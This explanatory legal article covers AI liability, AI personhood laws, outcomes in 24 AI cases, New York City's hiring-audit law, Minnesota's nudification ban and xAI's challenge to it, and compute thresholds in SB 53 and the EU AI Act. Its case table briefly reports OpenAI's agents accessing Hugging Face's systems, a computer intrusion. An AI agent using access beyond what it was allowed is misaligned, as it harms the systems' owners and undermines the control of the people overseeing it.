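The same rule has a drawback for victims. An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. Software is not an employee, so a victim usually has to show that the company itself was careless, unless product liability applies. A firm that replaces a careless clerk with a carefully tested chatbot may therefore be liable for fewer of the same mistakes. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), Ian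 Ayres and Jack Balkin propose that, since programs have no intentions, courts should judge the people and companies that deploy them by objective standards such as reasonable care. In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

### Whether the software should be a legal person

Several states have passed laws to stop AI from becoming a legal person, a status that would let it own property, make contracts and be sued. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, in provisions that also cover animals or features of the landscape such as rivers. A more detailed bill, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from marrying or managing a company, and hold the people and businesses behind them responsible for harm the systems cause.

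These laws are mostly precautions. American courts had already refused to recognise AI systems as inventors or authors, and Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity failed without any such statute. Their practical value is that they would stop a company from making its victims sue an AI system instead of the company itself.

Delaware, where two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated, is considering corporate personhood for firms that run autonomously. In July 2026 its officials announced a plan to grant it through a new legal structure, the AIC, according to Claims Journal. The state's existing corporation law requires every director to be a "natural person" (a human being), so software cannot sit on a board.

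Ordinary companies are legal persons, which is why Moffatt could bring a claim against an airline rather than against whoever set up its chatbot. An autonomous firm with the same status could hold money, buy insurance and pay a judgment. That could help someone harmed by software that nobody currently manages, because a court might otherwise struggle to find a defendant.

The danger comes from limited liability, the rule that a company's owners normally lose only what they invested. Someone could put a risky agent into an autonomous firm with a few hundred dollars in its account, leaving the agent's victims with a defendant that cannot pay. People who carelessly built or launched the agent could still be liable, but victims would have to prove the carelessness. Requiring minimum capital or insurance would reduce the problem. California, for example, requires driverless car companies to show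 that they can cover $5 million in damages.

Legal personhood would not solve the problem of intent, either. A court infers what an ordinary company intended from the people who acted for it, but an autonomous firm might have no such people. If its software broke into a computer, a prosecutor would have a legal person to charge but might still be unable to prove that the firm intended the break-in.

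## How often the definition decides the result

No published study appears to have measured how often an AI harm escapes the law because a legal definition does not apply. Such a study would need a list of harmful incidents, the legal outcome of each, and the reason each unsuccessful case failed. Researchers have collected parts of this information, but not all three for the same incidents.

### What the databases record

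George Washington University's law school runs a database of AI lawsuits. It tracked about 260 cases in March 2026, according to *Shaping Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (Dempsey, 2026). About 40 of them concerned the use of copyrighted works to train generative models. The database includes cases from the complaint onward, whether or not a court publishes a decision, according to the project's own description, GW Law's *DAIL*. The usual legal databases can be a year or two behind because they report opinions from finished cases, according to GW Today's *A Database from GW Law Informs Users on Litigation Relating to AI*. The article mentions searches by keyword, jurisdiction and area of application, but not by the reason a claim failed.

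A second collection, Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Regulation*, has the same limit. It describes 500 AI cases that researchers classified by jurisdiction, court, issue and year. Of these, 197 (39.4%) are disputes about the legal profession (92), intellectual property (56) or government use of AI (49). Someone would have to read the rulings to find out how often a word such as "publisher" or "product" decided the result.

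Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, start from reported harms instead of lawsuits. They could supply the list of incidents, but a researcher would still have to trace each one to its legal outcome.

Surveys of statutes come closer to showing how often the definition decides the result. The law article *The Emerging Danger of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* surveyed statutes nationwide and found that few states had effective laws on AI-generated abuse images. Such a survey can show which conduct a law's wording might miss, but not how many offenders went free as a result, because prosecutors may have had another charge available.

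### Twenty-four prominent cases

Without a proper study, the best substitute is to sort well-known cases by how they ended, as the table does for 24 lawsuits, prosecutions and official decisions. It leaves out warning letters, website seizures, unfinished investigations and lawsuits that ended without a ruling or penalty. The codes are the six endings from the neighbour's case, plus "open", "settled" and "unclear". The lawsuit against Lovo has two rows because the judge ruled opposite ways on two legal terms.

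| Case | Harm | Defined term | Result | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire's prosecution of Kramer | Fake Biden robocall | "Candidate"; "voting" | Acquittal without reasons | Unclear |
| FCC against Kramer | False caller ID on those calls | "Any person" | $6 million penalty | Caught |
| FCC against Lingo | Wrongly vouching for the caller ID | Verified link to the number | $1 million settlement | Settled |
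| League of Women Voters v. Kramer | Fake Biden robocall | "Artificial or prerecorded voice" | Judgment for the voters | Caught |
| Long Island deepfakes | Fake nudes of women from school | Image "taken" in private | Jail for other offences | Caught |
| Strahler | Real and fake nudes | "Digital forgery" | Prison, mostly for other crimes | Caught |
| Rotondo | Fake nudes | "Intimate image" | A$343,500 penalty | Caught |
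| Anderegg, possession charge | AI-made child abuse images | "Visual depiction" | Dismissed on constitutional grounds | Law falls |
| Lovo, copyright in cloned speech | Cloned voices | Rights in a "sound recording" | Dismissed | Category gap |
| Lovo, New York Civil Rights Law | Cloned voices | "Voice" | Claim may proceed | Open |
| Walters v. OpenAI | Invented embezzlement charge | Publication | Judgment for OpenAI | Another element fails |
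| Starbuck v. Google | Invented crimes | Publication | Claim may proceed | Open |
| Wolf River v. Google | Invented lawsuit | Publication | No ruling on liability | Open |
| Munich publishers v. Google | False link to scams | Google's own statement | Injunction; appeal announced | Caught |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | Suicide | "Product" | Settled after the claim survived | Settled |
| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases | Delusions and deaths | "Product" | Pending | Open |
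| Soelberg estate v. OpenAI | Murder and suicide | "Product" | Claim may proceed | Open |
| Ofcom and standalone Grok | Sexual deepfakes | "User-to-user" or "search" service | No power to investigate | Category gap |
| Waymo's U-turn | Traffic violation | "Driver" | No citation | Category gap |
| California DMV and Cruise | Pedestrian dragged | Permit holder | Action against the permit | Caught |
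| California DMV and Waymo | Cars in a closed work zone | Permit holder | Freeway ban | Caught |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Computer intrusion | "Intentionally accesses" | No ruling; intent seems absent | Another element fails |
| Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies | Chatbot posing as a psychiatrist | "Person" | Pending | Open |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Wrong advice on fares | Separate legal entity | About C$812 | Caught |

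Fifteen of the 24 cases have a clear outcome code. In nine the law covered the defendant, three were category gaps, two failed on another element, and in one the law was struck down. None ended in immunity or for lack of enforcement. Of the other nine cases, six are open, two settled and one is unclear. Because these totals count only prominent cases, three of fifteen is not an estimate of the share of AI harms that escape through a definition.

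The number of gaps also depends on how strict the test is. If only a judge's ruling counts, the copyright claim over cloned speech is the only gap, because Ofcom and the San Bruno police decided without a court that the laws they enforce did not apply. A looser test would add Kramer's acquittal and the Long Island case to these three, for a total of five.

Each of the three gaps left some legal remedy. The voice actors still have other claims against Lovo, British police could pursue people who made illegal images with Grok, and California could have restricted Waymo's permit.

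The nine "caught" rows are weaker evidence that old definitions work than they appear to be. Kramer, Strahler and Rotondo did not dispute the definitions under which they were caught. Google and Air Canada did argue that they were not responsible for their software's words, and both lost. No court has given a final ruling on "product" in any of the three rows where it appears.

### Cases that never reach a table

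An obvious gap in a law seldom produces a court case, because prosecutors do not usually bring charges that the law's wording plainly rules out. In Maine, a man photographed children at a soccer game and used AI to turn the pictures into sexually explicit images. Police knew who he was, but a state police lieutenant said the images were legal to possess under state law, according to a September 2025 Maine Monitor article excerpted by ACSOL, an advocacy group. *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images* (Davis, 2026) describes the case as a loophole that AI created. Federal law bans altered sexual images of identifiable children, so a federal prosecutor might still have had a case. But a database of lawsuits would not record the gap in state law.

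Civil wrongs can go unrecorded in the same way. If a lawyer tells a caller that no statute fits, there is no complaint for GW Law's students to find. Even when a gap in the law reaches court, it may get little notice. ACSOL also excerpts a local television report from August 2025 about an Indiana judge who acquitted a defendant in an AI child pornography case because the law was uncertain.

Other biases make gaps look more common than they are. Lawyers and journalists write more about the robotaxi with no driver to ticket than about Waymo's thousands of parking tickets. If each ticket had its own row, the three gaps would be a tiny share of the table. Routine criminal cases can be underrepresented too. NBC News identified 36 state and federal prosecutions in 22 states over three years that involved or mentioned AI-generated child abuse material, but only three defendants in the table faced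 charges of that kind.

NBC News also found that these cases were a tiny fraction of the reports about such material. Some reports may be about the same images or about people abroad, but the difference suggests that lack of enforcement is far more common than the table's zero implies.

The zero for immunity is misleading too, because lawyers have little reason to file a suit that Section 230 clearly bars. The statute has blocked at least one new AI law, California's AB 2655, which required platforms to block or label election deepfakes. In August 2025, a federal judge held that Section 230 prevented the state from enforcing the law against X and the video site Rumble, according to Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*.

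Settlements could raise or lower the count. A company may settle because it expects to lose an argument about a definition, or merely because it wants to avoid publicity.

These biases do not fully cancel out. Unrecorded gaps are probably a bigger problem in criminal law than in civil law, because police can often see from the wording that a charge would fail. In a civil case, a victim's lawyer can try several claims at once, as the voice actors' lawyers did.

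### New York City's hiring law

Researchers have studied the narrow definition in New York City's Local Law 144 more systematically, by checking hundreds of employers instead of waiting for lawsuits. Since July 5, 2023, the law has required employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. Penalties range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

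The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence that a selection method may be discriminatory. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum.

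*Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023) breaks the definition into three parts. The tool must use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. It must be used to make employment decisions or screen candidates. It must also "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion.

The department interprets the last part narrowly in its rules. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool qualifies only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

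Two employers could therefore buy the same résumé-scoring software and have different duties. If the first gives the score 50% of the weight in its decision and experience and an interview 25% each, it must commission an audit. If the second gives the interview 40% and the score and experience 30% each, it doesn't have to, as long as it never lets the score overrule the rest. A rejected applicant cannot see those percentages. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, a law firm's article on proposed state bills, says that employers can properly consider themselves not covered by the law as long as human managers play the predominant role.

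*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) tested how the law worked in practice. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and job pages of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices.

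A missing audit does not prove a violation. The employer may use no hiring tool, or one that falls outside the definition. It may be unaware of the law or still looking for an auditor. It may have completed an audit and decided not to publish it, or published it where the students could not find it. Employers can also email notices to applicants instead of posting them. The paper's term for this uncertainty is "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

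Employers' replies suggest that the definition decides the result, but they are not conclusive. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. That figure combines employers that used no such tool with those that used one but gave it too little weight for the law to cover it. Another employer said it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs, so the law changed its behaviour but did not lead to an audit.

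The published audits may also overrepresent good results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below that threshold and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Even under a broader definition, an employer may still see publishing a bad result as riskier than a city fine, because the result could help someone sue for discrimination.

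*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer search that found more audits but had similar results. It found 116 audits published by early November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant-tracking software, but the two percentages are not directly comparable because this software can store applications without scoring anyone.

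In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

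A narrow definition cannot explain those 17, because the employers had already published audits. Poor enforcement more likely explains why the problems went unnoticed. For the hundreds of employers with no audit, nobody can separate the effects of the definition, weak enforcement and non-use.

The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) says that the department has generally become more aggressive under Commissioner Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission, and has gained money and staff. If it is as aggressive with hiring tools and many more audits appear under the same definition, enforcement was probably the main obstacle. If inspectors instead find many employers weighting their tools just below the threshold,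 the main obstacle was probably the definition.

### How long gaps stay open

American states have been passing deepfake laws for several years, and dated counts of those laws show roughly how long it takes to close a gap in the law. The figures for sexual deepfakes come from Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025), its January 2026 update and *Forty-eight States Now Have Laws Addressing Sexually Explicit Deepfakes* (2026). The figures for election deepfakes count the states that Public Citizen's *Tracker* lists as ever having enacted a law.

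| Date | States with a law on sexual deepfakes | States that had enacted a law on election deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | No comparable figure | 5 |
| January 2025 | 32 | 21 |
| July 2025 | 45 | 28 |
| January 2026 | 46 | 28 |
| August 2026 | 48 | 33 |

Texas enacted the first election deepfake law in June 2019. According to Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, Montana became the 25th state to enact one in May 2025. Nevada followed in June. The median for the 50 states falls between those two, about six years after the Texas law. Seventeen states have still not acted, but that does not affect the median because more than half have.

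Six years may overstate the delay, since few voters had encountered a convincing political deepfake in 2019. Five states already had a law by the time of Kramer's robocalls in January 2024. Counting from then, the median wait for the other 45 was 18 months, because the 23rd of them acted in July 2025.

States moved faster on sexual deepfakes. The first laws date from 2019, and 32 states had one by January 2025, so the median wait was less than six years. Thirteen more states passed laws in the next six months, bringing the total to 45. By August 2026, only Ohio and New Mexico had none. One likely reason for the difference is that the First Amendment protects political speech more strongly.

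These waits overstate how long victims lacked protection. Ballotpedia counts only bills introduced since 2019, but states have passed laws on computer-generated child abuse images since the 1990s. For adult images, MultiState's *States Address the Alarming Proliferation of Nonconsensual Sexual Deepfakes* notes an argument that many existing laws were broad enough to cover them. RAINN, an organisation that supports victims of sexual violence, disagrees. New York's old wording supports RAINN's view, but the answer depends on each state's statute. Federal law can also apply where a state has no law of its own, as it did in Strahler's conviction, when Ohio had no sexual deepfake law.

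A state can also count as covered when its protection is partial. Public Citizen's *Tracker* for intimate deepfakes listed enacted laws in 46 states in October 2025, but the laws in Mississippi and West Virginia covered only minors. Of the 28 states with laws on election deepfakes in July 2025, 18 applied them only within a set period around an election.

Some election laws did not last. A court struck down Hawaii's, and in August 2025 another permanently blocked California's AB 2839, a ban on deceptive election content, on First Amendment grounds. California appealed. Massachusetts enacted a law in November 2024 that expired the following February. The state still had no replacement heading into the 2026 midterms, as Curi and Deehan (2026) reported in *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind*.

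The counts for child abuse images are too inconsistent for a similar estimate. Davis reported in January 2026 that MultiState, a government relations firm, had counted 28 states that had banned the creation of AI-generated material. Enough Abuse, an advocacy group, counts 45 states that have criminalised computer-generated or AI-generated material, up from 37 in an earlier count reported by States Newsroom. A state can ban possession or distribution without banning creation, which may explain much of the difference.

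The time taken to close the three gaps in the case table varies just as widely. Ofcom said on February 3, 2026 that it could not investigate standalone Grok. Parliament gave ministers the power to regulate such services 85 days later, on April 29, but the regulations will not arrive before 2027. California police gained the power to issue notices to robotaxi companies nine or ten months after the San Bruno U-turn, under a law the state had already passed in 2024. Congress has not closed the copyright gap over cloned speech.

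## Laws defined by what a system can do

Most laws on sexual deepfakes apply to someone who publishes a fake picture. Minnesota has tried to avoid their gaps by regulating the software. Its 2026 statute applies to anyone who controls a tool that can realistically undress a real person in a photograph with little skill from the user. This is probably the clearest capability-based definition in American AI law so far, but a federal appeals court has suspended the statute.

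### The Minnesota statute

Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, a tool "nudifies" an image or video of an identifiable person if the result shows an intimate part that the original did not. The result must also be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to the person depicted. The statute uses the definition of "intimate part" in the state's criminal code. That definition, quoted in Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on*, includes the genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast.

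Anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service must not let a user access, download or use it to nudify an image, and must not nudify one on a user's behalf. Nobody may advertise such a service. The statute exempts tools that require "technical skill", meaning substantial skill and judgement by a human who directs the output. A company that makes conventional editing software does not break the law if a retoucher uses it to paint a nude body onto a photograph.

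The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use of the tool, but not for each view of the picture. A thousand uses could in theory cost a company $500 million. The person depicted can also sue for punitive damages, a court order and up to three times her actual losses. A Minnesota court can hear the case if either side lives in the state. Penalties go into an account for victims of crime, according to Davis and Pampuch (2026), in *Act Summary*.

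Laws aimed at publication also did not help three women who testified to a Minnesota House committee in February 2026. A man they knew had used AI to make sexual images of them. One woman said he had started with a family photo from her private Facebook account and had done the same to more than 80 other women. CNBC had reported in 2025 that he did not distribute the images, so he had apparently committed no crime. The Take It Down Act would not have helped either, since it does not punish making a forgery.

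The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) lists other weaknesses of the older laws. A platform can remove a picture only after somebody finds it. To charge the person who made it, prosecutors must identify him and have jurisdiction over him, but more than half of victims do not know who he is. Enforcing Minnesota's statute requires identifying only the company behind the tool. The statute also covers the nudify sites that may fall outside the federal removal rules.

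The definition also has weak points. The exemption for skilled work depends on how hard the work is, which keeps changing. Photo editors now include AI tools that fill in part of a picture from a short description, and an improvement to one of these tools could turn an exempt program into a prohibited one. The words "owns or controls" also suit an online service better than a model that anyone can download. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the developer cannot stop other people from running copies.

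The statute leaves Section 230 unchanged, so a company could still argue that its users provided the images. That argument is hard to make because the user supplies only a clothed photograph and the software generates the nude body.

### xAI's objections

xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the law took effect. Its image tool, Grok Imagine, had caused much of the concern behind the law. After Grok gained a new image-editing feature on X, it produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) repeats the estimate, which works out at about 190 images a minute. "Sexualised" is not the same as "nudified", so the figure does not tell us how many of the pictures Minnesota's law would have covered. xAI's own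 figures also suggest a large problem. Gizmodo reports that the company claims to have suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent 73,604 reports to the national clearing house for child exploitation, which led to at least 244 arrests.

xAI accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes of others without consent. It argues that this law covers far more than that.

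One of xAI's complaints is that "intimate part" includes much that people show in public, so the law could apply to a picture of a shirtless man or a joke image of two well-known governors as sumo wrestlers. The state answers in its memorandum that the wrong lies in showing a part of the body that the person had not chosen to show in that picture. A competitive swimmer photographed in a Speedo made that choice, but a fully clothed man whose photo is edited by software to put him in a Speedo did not, and the state accepts that its law covers the edited photo. This is a significant concession, because a fake beach photo of a colleague would expose the company to the same maximum penalty as a pornographic one.

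xAI also objects that the statute has no exceptions for political, artistic, medical or educational images. The state replies that people can still make such images with tools that take skill, and that parody is exempt anyway because nobody would take it for real. The second point only partly works. The statute asks whether a viewer would believe that the body part belongs to the person, not whether he would believe that the event happened. No one would think the governors had taken up sumo, but someone might well think that the bellies and thighs were theirs.

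The statute also makes no exception for consent. An adult may not use an automatic tool to nudify her own photograph, even though doing so harms nobody. The state points out that she can simply take a nude photograph. That works in most cases, but not for a patient who wants to see what her body might look like after breast reconstruction.

xAI separately argues that the state has less reason to prohibit an image that never leaves the user's phone. The state says that the tool has already shown the image to somebody, namely the user, and that the injury to the victim's dignity happens at that moment. The Supreme Court's protection for obscene material at home does not clearly help xAI here, since the Minnesota law does not punish anyone for having a picture. It regulates the business that supplied it.

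The state has a weaker answer about users who defeat a company's safeguards. The statute does not require proof that the company intended the misuse, knew about it, or was careless. xAI calls this strict liability and says it would deter companies that prohibit nudification and enforce the rule. The state replies that xAI evidently knows how to detect illegal uses, since it counts them, yet has failed to stop them. That suggests xAI could do more, but no company can stop every attempt. A court could soften the law by interpreting the word "allow" to exclude misuse that a company took reasonable steps to prevent. The text permits that reading but does not require it.

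### Speech or machinery

The statute's constitutionality may depend on whether it regulates speech or a machine. American courts apply their strictest test to a law that singles out speech for what it communicates. The state must then show that no less restrictive law would work as well. A law that burdens speech only incidentally faces an easier test.

xAI argues for the strict test because the definition depends on what a picture shows. The state argues that it is regulating a feature of a tool, one that xAI admits it can switch off. It borrows a comparison from a 2024 appeals court decision about software that breaks copy protection: selling lock picks to people who burgle bookshops is not expression just because the burglars want to read.

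The comparison with a lock pick is imperfect, because a lock pick opens a door regardless of what is behind it, but nobody can tell whether a tool nudifies without looking at the picture it made. Any law that defines generative software by what it can do has this difficulty, because what the software can do is produce particular words or images.

The state also relies on *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which the Supreme Court allowed copyright owners to pursue companies that distributed file-sharing software, partly because suing every user was impractical. The state says that pursuing people who spread fake nudes is like "setting out buckets" instead of fixing the leak. But the companies in *Grokster* were liable because they had encouraged people to infringe copyright. In 1984 the Court had protected the makers of video recorders, which could also be used to infringe, because the machines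 had substantial lawful uses. Grok Imagine has lawful uses too, though the state argues that only its nudification feature should be considered, which has few.

xAI has another hurdle. It asked for the law to be blocked before the state had applied it to anyone, so it must show that a substantial share of the law's applications would be unconstitutional. The state notes that child abuse images and obscenity have no constitutional protection, and that xAI has offered no figures for the protected pictures it says the law would suppress. The law professor Jeff Kosseff thought that Minnesota probably had a stronger case than California had when it defended its law on election deepfakes, which restricted political speech (*MPR News' Minnesota Now with Nina Moini*, 2026).

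### The lawsuit so far, and its effect on Grok

No judge has yet decided whether the law is constitutional. In a two-page *Order* on July 31, Judge Donovan Frank (2026) refused to stop the law from taking effect the next day. The governor had signed it in early May, and a company facing immediate harm would not have waited nearly three months to sue.

The US Justice Department filed a statement in August. The department took no side on whether the judge should suspend the law, but argued that the law goes further than federal law, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*.

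On September 4, Frank also refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He again found that xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm, and he held that the public interest favoured the state. He called the constitutional questions complex and left them for later, as MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports. Days later he declined to suspend the law during xAI's appeal, according to Miller's *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal* (2026).

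The Eighth Circuit suspended Minnesota's nudification law on October 2 (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). The order is therefore poor evidence of what, if anything, is wrong with the law. Earlier in 2026, the same court upheld a refusal to suspend Minnesota's law on election deepfakes. Delay had counted against the challengers in that case too, so the judges may have found xAI's free speech argument more persuasive. Or they may just have wanted to keep penalties from accumulating during the appeal. No later ruling appears to have been reported.

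According to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026), xAI told the court that it had already disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and added restrictions based on location. It also reported moderating over 10% more image-editing prompts from those users. These are the company's own claims, and it had a reason to emphasise the burden of complying. Still, a law aimed at the tool seems to have changed a major product within weeks, before the state had fined anyone. The 10% figure could support either side, because it does not separate prompts for fake nudes from harmless prompts that the new filter caught by mistake. It is unclear whether xAI restored the features after October 2.

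### Adding a purpose: Texas and Britain

Texas and Britain regulate similar tools, but their laws also depend on why someone made the tool.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing child abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes. xAI's complaint about users who defeat safeguards would be a weak objection to such a law, because a company that builds a general image tool and tries to block abuse does not have that sole intent.

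The Texas wording also makes evasion easy. A nudify site could add a feature for trying on jackets and argue that it had more than one purpose. Prosecutors can ordinarily prove intent from conduct, and a site that advertises "undress any girl" would have trouble persuading a jury, but "sole" is a hard standard to meet. The large general-purpose tools that many people use fall outside the rule almost by definition, even if the company knows that thousands of people misuse its product every day.

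Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. Suppose a man downloads an ordinary image model, trains it on abuse images until it reliably produces new ones, then deletes every picture and keeps the model. The older British offences cover photographs and pseudo-photographs, and a file of model weights is neither. The new offence covers his adapted model but not the ordinary one he started from, because nobody made or adapted that one to create abuse images, even if a determined user could get it to produce similar ones.

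The British test is narrower than Minnesota's and easier for developers of general-purpose tools to comply with. It works best where offenders build specialised tools. It would have done little about Grok, because xAI built its editing feature for the general public.

British drafters also met a practical problem with capability, because the obvious way to find out whether a model can make abuse images is to ask it for some, and that is itself a crime. In November 2025 the government announced that it would let approved AI developers and child protection groups test models without committing an offence. Minnesota's statute has no exception for testing, so a company that lets outside testers try to break its safeguards could, under the statute, be allowing users to nudify an image each time a tester succeeds.

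### Computing power as a stand-in

It is easy to see whether a tool turns photos of people into nude images, but much harder to establish whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. A legislature may want safeguards in place before anyone knows whether a model can do these things. Lawmakers have therefore used a compute threshold, set as a number of arithmetic operations used in training, as a proxy for what a model can do, because models trained with more computing power have generally been more capable.

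California's SB 53 applies to a "frontier model", which it defines as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes by the developer, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. The strictest duties apply to developers that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

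The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower than California's, at 10^25 training operations. The Act imposes extra duties on models with "systemic risk", mainly those with capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold qualifies, but its developer can argue that it does not. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its test results, its autonomy and how many businesses use it. The EU's definition is therefore based on capability, and the threshold only determines who has to argue first, whereas California uses the threshold itself as the definition.

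A model can be among the most capable in the world without being a "frontier model" under California law. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the computing power used to train them had typically been too high.

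This does not exempt Anthropic from SB 53. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above the threshold, and Kaplan's statement doesn't rule out that Anthropic has done so. If Anthropic has trained such a model, it must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and it must not punish employees who report serious dangers. But the framework has to cover only its frontier models, and Anthropic has to publish a report, including a summary of its risk assessments, only when it releases one of those. The statute doesn't require a report for a Claude model below the threshold, however capable the model is. Anthropic regularly publishes such reports anyway, but a competitor with the same kind of model could legally choose not to.

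Progress in training methods makes the mismatch worse each year. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that developers need about six times less computing power each year to reach a given level of capability. If that rate holds, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take

10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25

operations in a year, and about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. It would drop below even the European number after some 15 months. The estimate is uncertain and won't hold equally for every skill, but a much slower rate would only delay the result. At threefold a year, the same drop would take about 25 months.

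Whether this matters depends on what the threshold is for. If lawmakers want to monitor the most advanced models at any given time, they can adjust the number as the industry changes. If they are worried about a fixed danger, such as a model giving useful help with a pathogen, a constant number misses more dangerous models every year, because smaller companies reach the same ability with less computing power. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

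Other techniques also make training compute a less reliable measure of what a model can do. A model can answer harder questions by using more computing power on each answer, which a count of training operations ignores. A small model can learn from text that a larger one generated. The recitals of the EU's Act include the computing power used to generate such training data, at least in principle, while California's definition does not mention it.

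Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler nonetheless make a good case for thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that thresholds should be a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, not the final test of risk. Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use, but it can test for dangerous skills only once it has a model to test. Regulators can check the amount of computing power against hardware and electricity use. Thresholds also cost little to apply and spare almost every university and small company expensive evaluations that would find nothing.

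A filter like this is safer if it includes too many models rather than too few, because later tests will clear a harmless model, but nobody will examine a dangerous one that the filter missed. That favours a low threshold and a power to add models that fall below it, as in Europe. California has a higher threshold and no such power, so it depends more on the proxy being accurate.

### The autodialer and the review generator

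Congress used a capability-based definition in 1991, long before generative AI. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act limits calls from an "automatic telephone dialing system", as well as calls that use artificial voices. It defines such a system as equipment with the "capacity" to store or produce telephone numbers, "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them. Telemarketers were then using machines that dialled numbers at random or in sequence, sometimes tying up every line in a hospital.

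Companies later moved to dialling from stored lists of customers. Noah Duguid kept receiving text messages from Facebook about attempts to log in to an account he had never had. A federal appeals court allowed him to sue, reasoning that a system could be an autodialer if it stored numbers and dialled them automatically. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him, holding that an autodialer must use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce numbers.

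The grammar could have supported either reading, but the justices also worried about how much Duguid's reading would cover. Nearly every smartphone can store numbers and dial them automatically, so on his reading ordinary people might have broken federal law by using their phones. The wording of the definition had not changed, but the capability it described was rare in 1991 and had since become universal. The Court's narrower reading keeps the definition from covering ordinary smartphone use, but it also lets a company send automated texts from a stored list without meeting the definition.

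The Court left open what "capacity" means. The FCC had once counted what equipment could do after a software change as part of its capacity, until another appeals court rejected that approach in 2018, partly because anyone can download an app. AI models raise the same question more sharply. A general image model with a working filter cannot nudify anyone, but a user who removes the filter or trains the model a little further may give it that ability. Minnesota's law partly avoids the problem because its test is what the service lets users do, not what its software could be made to do.

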